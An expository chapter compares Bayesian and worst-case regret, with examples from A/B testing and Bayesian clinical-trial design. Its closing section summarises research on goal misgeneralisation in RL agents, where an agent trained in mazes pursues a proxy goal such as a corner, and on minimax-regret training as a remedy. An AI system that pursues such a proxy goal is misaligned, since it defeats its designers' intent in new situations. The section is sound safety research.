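Averaging regret over a prior makes sense if θ varies from task to task in the way the prior describes, or if one person's beliefs should settle the decision. Using worst-case regret makes sense if nobody can agree on a prior, or if small losses in one state cannot make up for large losses in another. Many real problems meet only some of these conditions.

### Many tasks from one population

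The most concrete argument for Bayesian regret treats the prior as a frequency. It applies when a learner faces many tasks, each with a θ drawn from the same distribution Q, and cares about the total loss. By the law of large numbers, the average regret per task is then close to the Bayesian regret under Q. Baudry and colleagues mostly study regret at a fixed θ, but they note that a Bayesian guarantee can use the information in the prior, which especially helps a learner who faces many problems from the same source.

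Suppose a firm faces the two-state problem 1,000 times, and G holds in 99% of cases. "Always B" loses about 1,000 in total, give or take 300, while the 100-round trial loses about 2,500. A firm that faces the problem only once has a 1% chance of losing 100 with "always B".

The firm can check this kind of prior against its records. "Always B" is better than the trial only if L holds in fewer than 2.7% of tasks. If L held in one of 100 past tasks, a 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from almost 0 to 5.4%, so the firm can't tell from its records which option is better. If L held in ten of 1,000 past tasks, the interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so "always B" is better.

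But future tasks may come from a different distribution. If L becomes five times as common, "always B" loses 5 per task and the trial loses only 2.9. A firm that always plays B will notice the change, but one that always plays A has no records that could show its prior is out of date.

### One person's beliefs

A prior can also describe what a person believes about a single θ. Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution over the states. One axiom requires someone who prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires a person choosing between two options to ignore any state in which both give the same result.

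Worst-case rules break these axioms. Minimax regret can rank x above y, y above z and z above x, as in Anderson and Zachary's example. Maximin violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose x pays 3 and 1 in two states, y pays 2 in both, and x and y pay the same amount in a third state. If that amount is 5, maximin selects y, but if it is 0, maximin ranks x and y equally.

The axioms lead to Bayesian regret only if utility also rises in proportion to reward. The policy with the highest expected utility is then the one with the lowest Bayesian regret. This assumption can fail, for example when a clinic would have to close if it lost 60 and so cannot treat a 1% risk of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 1.

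The axioms require a person's choices to be consistent, but not their beliefs to be accurate. Someone who is certain of L without any evidence can satisfy all of them and still lose 100 in state G. A defender can reply that no decision rule turns bad information into good decisions. They can add that a rough prior is enough for someone without a precise one, because near a crossing point the choice hardly affects average regret. But a second person with different beliefs still has no reason to accept the first person's average.

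### The complete class theorem

A policy is admissible if no other policy has equal or lower regret at every θ and strictly lower regret at some θ. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem states that, under regularity conditions, every admissible policy is either Bayes-optimal for some prior or a limit of such policies.

If there are finitely many parameters, the geometric proof of the minimax theorem needs only a small change to prove this one. In the set S of achievable regrets, let x be the point that belongs to an admissible policy. No point in S is lower than x in every coordinate, because such a policy would beat the admissible one everywhere. A hyperplane therefore separates S from the points that are lower everywhere, and as before it gives non-negative weights q₁, …, qₙ with

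$$\sum_i q_i\,y_i\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,x_i\quad\text{for every } y \text{ in } S .$$

Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior under which the policy has the lowest possible average regret.

We can use the theorem to show that a policy can be improved. Quitting B whenever losses exceed wins by ten, however many rounds remain, is not Bayes-optimal for any prior, because a Bayesian with one round left quits as soon as the probability of G is below one half, while a Bayesian with hundreds of rounds left continues at a much lower probability. By the theorem, some other policy has regret at least as low in both states and lower in one. The gain is negligible here, because the chance of still being near the threshold after 900 rounds is below one in a hundred million.

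Admissibility is a poor guide to whether a policy is good. "Always A" has a regret of 100 in state G, but it is admissible because any policy with zero regret in state L must always play A. The 100-round trial is inadmissible, but its regret never exceeds 11.5. Thompson sampling is also inadmissible, although its Bayesian regret in this problem is at most twice the optimum. The prior that makes a policy Bayes-optimal may also be one nobody believes, such as a point mass on L.

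The converse of the theorem does not always hold. With finitely many parameters, a Bayes-optimal policy is admissible if its prior gives every θ positive weight, since any policy that beat it would have a lower average under that prior. With a flat prior on infinitely many values, a Bayes-optimal policy can be inadmissible. Suppose we observe ten unknown means once each, with noise of standard deviation 1. Under the flat prior, the Bayes estimate of each mean is its own observation, which gives an expected total squared error of 10 whatever the means are. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls all the observations towards zero, has a lower expected error for every possible set of means, and its expected error is 2 when they are all zero.

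With finitely many parameters, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of prior weights over the parameters. Even a minimax policy, chosen to keep worst-case regret low, is Bayes-optimal under the least favourable prior. Bayesians and frequentists choose from the same set of policies but disagree about where the weights should come from.

### Reasons to use the worst case

People who disagree about the prior can still accept a bound that holds at every θ, because it also bounds the average regret under each person's prior. Suppose a manufacturer gives G a probability of 0.9 and a regulator gives it 0.1. "Always B" has an average regret of 10 for the manufacturer and 90 for the regulator. Quitting B once it has eight more losses than wins has a regret of about 4 in either state, so its average regret is about 4 for both. The drawback is that the worst-case measure does not use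 anything the two agree on. If both thought G more likely than not, both would prefer a policy with a little more regret in L and less in G.

The worst case has a more literal meaning when an opponent chooses θ. This opponent must know the policy, gain from the learner's losses and be able to control θ. Hamidi and Bayati's rival marketplace, which uses its better data to choose what the learner sees, comes close. Most environments don't respond in this way, and treating them as opponents can make a manageable problem look hopeless. Min and Russo ask why A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users, work when user behaviour keeps changing. Strong performance is impossible if an adversary controls the changes, but they show that it is possible in milder environments.

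In one example, the rewards of two arms share fast, erratic swings, while each arm also drifts slowly on its own. The better arm changed only five times in 1,000 periods in one simulated path. The regret of ordinary Thompson sampling, and of versions that use only recent rewards, depended on the speed of the separate drifts, and the shared swings made almost no difference. A standard worst-case bound for drifting rewards grows as V^{1/3}T^{2/3}, where V is the total change in mean rewards, including the shared swings that don't affect which arm is better.

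When a decision happens only once or cannot be reversed, no later tasks can make up for a loss, so good long-run performance is not a reason to average over tasks. Averaging can still be justified, because Savage's axioms also apply to single decisions. Minimax regret does not always protect against disaster. Suppose a risky option pays −100 in one state and 200 in the other, while a safe one pays 0 in both. The largest regret is 100 for the risky option and 200 for the safe one, so minimax regret picks the risky option. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the loss of 100 should use maximin or a limit on losses instead.

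Different people may also bear the loss in different states. Suppose 100 towns each face the two-state problem, and G is true in 99 of them. If every town always plays B, the total loss is 100, all borne by the patients of one town. If every town runs the trial, the total is about 253, but no town's expected loss exceeds 11.5. "Always B" does better on average because the gains in 99 towns offset the loss in the other, although nobody compensates that town.

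Minimising worst-case regret also has ethical problems. It ranks an outcome where 99 towns lose 10 each above one where a single town loses 11. It also measures each town against the best that town could have had, so a town where every treatment works badly can have low regret and get no special attention. A planner could instead minimise the total loss subject to a cap on any one town's loss.

### Objections to the worst case

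Choosing a class of parameters is also an assumption about the world, because it means judging which parameters are possible, much as a Bayesian judges which are likely. For T = 10,000, the rough formula for two arms gave a worst-case regret of about 300, at a gap of 0.03. If we rule out gaps smaller than 0.1, the worst case falls to 92. A class certain to include the truth may give a bound too weak to be useful, and a narrower one, like the two demand curves in Dai and colleagues' pricing problem, may leave out the truth.

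The worst instance may also be implausible. In the same two-armed problem, the hardest gap shrinks as the horizon grows, but the real difference between two treatments does not depend on the length of the trial. A policy designed for the hardest gap may have higher regret at the gaps people expect.

Supporters of worst-case regret can reply that a guarantee holds whether or not the worst instance is likely. If the worst-case regret is small enough to accept, nobody needs to estimate how likely that instance is. The objection that the worst instance may be unlikely is stronger when we use worst-case regret to rank policies, because the ranking then depends entirely on the hardest instances. Minimax regret has the further problem that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others.

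### Between one prior and the worst case

A learner who can't choose one prior may be able to describe a set Γ of plausible ones. The Γ-minimax policy minimises the largest Bayesian regret over that set:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{Q\in\Gamma}\;BR(T,\pi,Q).$$

Robbins and I. J. Good proposed the idea in the early 1950s. The measure equals Bayesian regret when Γ contains a single prior and worst-case regret when Γ contains all priors.

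Suppose a learner knows only that the weight on G is between 0.5 and 0.99. The least favourable weight in the two-state problem is about 0.21, and the closest weight in this range is 0.5, so the Γ-minimax learner acts as if the weight were 0.5. The upper end of the range does not affect the choice, even if most of the learner's evidence favours weights near it.

Another way to build Γ is to start from a preferred prior Q and allow for a probability ε that it is wrong in some unknown way. The worst alternative prior puts all its weight on the hardest θ, so the largest Bayesian regret over this set is

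$$(1-\varepsilon)\,BR(T,\pi,Q)\;+\;\varepsilon\,\sup_{\theta}R(T,\pi,\theta).$$

The score is a weighted average of the two measures, and ε represents how much the learner distrusts the prior. The table applies the score to rules that quit B when losses exceed wins by a fixed number, for T = 1000 and a preferred weight of 0.99 on G.

| Policy | Regret in G | Regret in L | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.3 |
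|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 31 |
| Quit B at −22 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| Quit B at −18 | 0.07 | 9.0 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| Quit B at −13 | 0.51 | 6.5 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Quit B at −8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

With no distrust (ε = 0), the best of these rules is to quit at −22. The best threshold is −18 with 5% distrust and −13 with 30%. "Always B" is much less attractive even at 5%. The three thresholds perform similarly at 5%, so the learner only needs a rough value of ε.

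An instance-dependent bound limits regret at every θ by a formula in θ, so it doesn't require choosing weights for the values of θ in advance. Maximising the formula over θ gives a worst-case bound, and averaging it over a prior gives a Bayesian one. The formula can also show which values of θ make a problem easy. For success-or-failure rewards, Baudry and colleagues cite a bound of order √(μ*(1−μ*)KT log K), where μ* is the success rate of the best arm, for a policy whose probability of playing an arm falls exponentially as evidence against that arm builds up. If the best arm succeeds 99% of the time, the bound is about a fifth of its value at 50%.

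Such a formula has to be accurate at the horizon in question. Baudry and colleagues point out that a good worst-case bound also requires controlling the lower-order terms that the Lai–Robbins formula leaves out. At the hardest θ, these terms are as large as the leading one.

Analysts can also publish the whole regret curve and let readers choose the weights. In the table, the two regret columns are the whole curve, and anyone can calculate the other columns from them. With more unknowns, the curve is too large to compute in full. A grid of ten success rates for each of ten arms has ten billion points, so the analyst has to pick a few, and the hard cases may lie between them. Readers who see the same curve can still disagree about which policy to use.

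### Online experiments

Large internet companies fit the population argument most closely, because they run thousands of A/B tests. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* how to use the estimates from many tests to improve the estimate for each one. Min and Russo suggest that companies can also use past tests to learn how quickly the effects of a change tend to drift.

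Suppose, for example, that the estimated effects in past tests have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.4. The true effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3. If they are normally distributed with mean zero, the best estimate of an effect is 0.3²/0.5² = 36% of the measured value, so a measured gain of 2 points becomes an estimated gain of 0.72 points.

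The answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Suppose that the effects of 99% of ideas have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and those of the other 1% have a standard deviation of 2.8. The overall standard deviation is still 0.3. But a measured gain of 1 point now gives an estimated effect of 0.08, because the gain is probably noise. A measured gain of 2 points gives an estimate of 1.95, because the idea is probably one of the rare successes.

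The shape of the prior also affects how to run the tests. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best strategy depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, large successes that small tests can detect. In the example, a test with a quarter of the users has a sampling error of 0.8, still small enough to detect a gain of 2.8.

So the decision depends most on the prior probability of very large effects, which is the part hardest to estimate from past records. If one idea in 1,000 has an enormous effect, a company that has run 1,000 tests still has a 37% chance of never having seen one. Even so, the case for Bayesian regret is strong here, because the company runs many tests, adds up their gains and losses, and keeps correcting the prior with new results. A company with no such history can't make this argument. *Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests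 Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria* applies minimax regret to A/B tests instead.

### Clinical trials

A drug company usually runs few trials of a given drug, and patients are harmed if a regulator approves a drug that doesn't work. The company also gains from approval, so the regulator has reason to doubt the company's prior. These conditions favour scoring at fixed parameter values, although regulators measure errors in approving drugs rather than regret over rounds. The conventional standard fixes the drug's effect at zero and requires that the trial then succeed with a probability of at most 0.025.

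The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers trials that declare success if the posterior probability that the effect exceeds a threshold is above some level c. The sponsor can choose c so that the error rate when the treatment has no effect is at most 2.5%. The draft suggests choosing c this way mainly for adaptive designs, which change course as data arrive, and for priors that carry little information. With a flat prior and a single analysis, c = 0.975 is enough. If the sponsor checks the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first success, c = 0.975 gives an error rate of about 7%, so c has to rise to about 0.992.

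Alternatively, the sponsor can interpret the posterior directly. If c is 0.98, the drug has at most a 2% chance of not working, provided the prior is an accurate summary of the evidence. The draft allows this for trials that borrow information from earlier studies, if the FDA agrees. A late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

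The draft also mentions success criteria that minimise expected loss, which is Bayesian regret for a single decision. If approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the regulator should approve a drug when the probability that it works exceeds 39/40, or 0.975.

In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, the statistician Frank Harrell objects to fixed-parameter error rates, arguing that they depend on unknowable assumptions about the effect. The conventional rate is the chance of a positive result if the drug does nothing, but a patient wants to know the chance that a positive result is wrong. Harrell also says that the common practice of planning around a fixed sample size leads to trials that run too long, and gives an estimate that futile trials could have stopped after a third of their course.

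The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a children's trial estimates an effect with a standard error of 1, and the sponsor takes a normal prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 from trials in adults. With c = 0.975, the trial succeeds if the estimate is above 0.77. If the drug does nothing in children, the trial still succeeds 22% of the time. If the prior is right, only 0.4% of successful trials are wrong.

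Harrell notes in his slides that such errors are acceptable by definition if the reviewer shares the sponsor's prior, so the dispute is about what happens if the reviewer doesn't. If the effects of such drugs in children really have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 15% of successful trials are wrong. The regulator can calculate the 22% without believing either prior.

The FDA draft deals with this disagreement by separating the two roles of a prior. The analysis prior goes into the posterior, and the design prior supplies the true effects in simulations that test the design. The draft recommends trying several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones, which is close to the Γ-minimax approach without taking the maximum over priors. To see what happens if the data conflict with the prior, it also recommends simulating a broad range of fixed treatment effects, including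 no effect, which amounts to publishing part of the curve.

The next table does this for the children's trial. The last column uses a mixture prior that gives half its weight to the adult data and half to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

| True effect in children | Chance of success, flat prior | Chance of success, adult prior | Chance of success, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
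| −1 | 0.2% | 4% | 1% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 22% | 11% |
| 1 | 17% | 59% | 41% |
| 2 | 52% | 89% | 78% |

The adult prior raises the chance of detecting a real effect, but also of approving a useless drug. On its own, it gives a probability of 0.977 that the drug works, which meets the success criterion before any child enrols. The draft warns about this problem and recommends discounting adult data. The mixture prior borrows less when the children's results disagree with the adults', and it halves the rate of approving a drug that has no effect.

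Ji (2026) reads the draft similarly in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, saying that sponsors must justify their success criteria and priors and evaluate the design's performance before the trial starts. The ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, also supports adaptive designs in its draft *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), as long as they don't lower regulatory standards.

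### Training agents when the telling cases are rare

In reinforcement learning, a designer often trains an agent on many simulated situations, or levels, and hopes it will behave well in new ones. The standard method maximises the agent's average reward over a fixed distribution of levels, which also minimises Bayesian regret with that distribution as the prior.

The training levels may not distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for cheese. The two behave differently only in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation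 occurs if the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training finds some policy within ε of the best possible score. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average regret is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training on average reward can therefore produce such a policy. More generally, an average regret of at most ε over all levels limits the average regret on the distinguishing levels only to ε/α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, this bound is 10, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1.

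Minimax-regret training instead minimises regret on the worst level. In the basic model the agent sees the whole level, so one policy can be optimal on every level and the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of this has regret of at most ε on every level, however rare, so its average reward is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound on regret increases from ε to ε plus the minimax regret, which may no longer be zero.

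With perfect optimisation, training for average reward or for minimax regret would make no difference. The policy with the best average reward is optimal on every level with positive weight, however small. The case for minimax regret here is that real training is imperfect, and mistakes on rare levels barely affect the average, so training on the average does little to correct them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two objectives in three grid-world mazes, varying the share of telling levels from 0.001% to 10%. To optimise the average, they used domain randomisation, which trains on levels drawn from the fixed distribution. For minimax regret, they used two methods in which an adversary looks for levels with high regret. The simpler method, robust prioritised level replay, replays high-regret levels that it has already sampled. ACCEL also makes small edits to them. They estimated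 the regret on each level in two ways, either from the best reward achieved there during training or from an exact solution of the level.

| Environment | Training on average reward | Training on regret |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese is usually in the corner | Needs about 10% telling levels | All versions succeed at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| The cheese is usually on a dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeeds at some lower shares |
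| The mouse collects keys to open chests | Needs about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeds at every positive share tested; with estimated regret it does worse than average-reward training |

The method that failed in the last environment had a biased estimate of regret. Chests are rare in the telling levels, so the agent seldom achieves a high reward by chance. The method then treats the best reward seen so far as the best possible, which makes its estimate of regret too low. As a result, the adversary chose these levels too seldom. Minimax regret requires a good estimate of the oracle's reward, whereas training on average reward doesn't require an oracle.

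Replacing regret with plain reward doesn't solve this problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the highest worst-case reward can also lead to misgeneralisation if some levels offer little reward to any policy. An adversary that minimises reward will then choose these hopeless levels, which teach the agent nothing, as Savage's objection to maximin would suggest. Regret on them is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret ignores them.

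The guarantee also depends on the class of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can generate telling levels and reward the intended behaviour correctly in them. If the training distribution contains no telling levels, replaying sampled levels cannot help. ACCEL still prevented misgeneralisation then if its edits could create telling levels, but the version in the main experiments used edits that could not.
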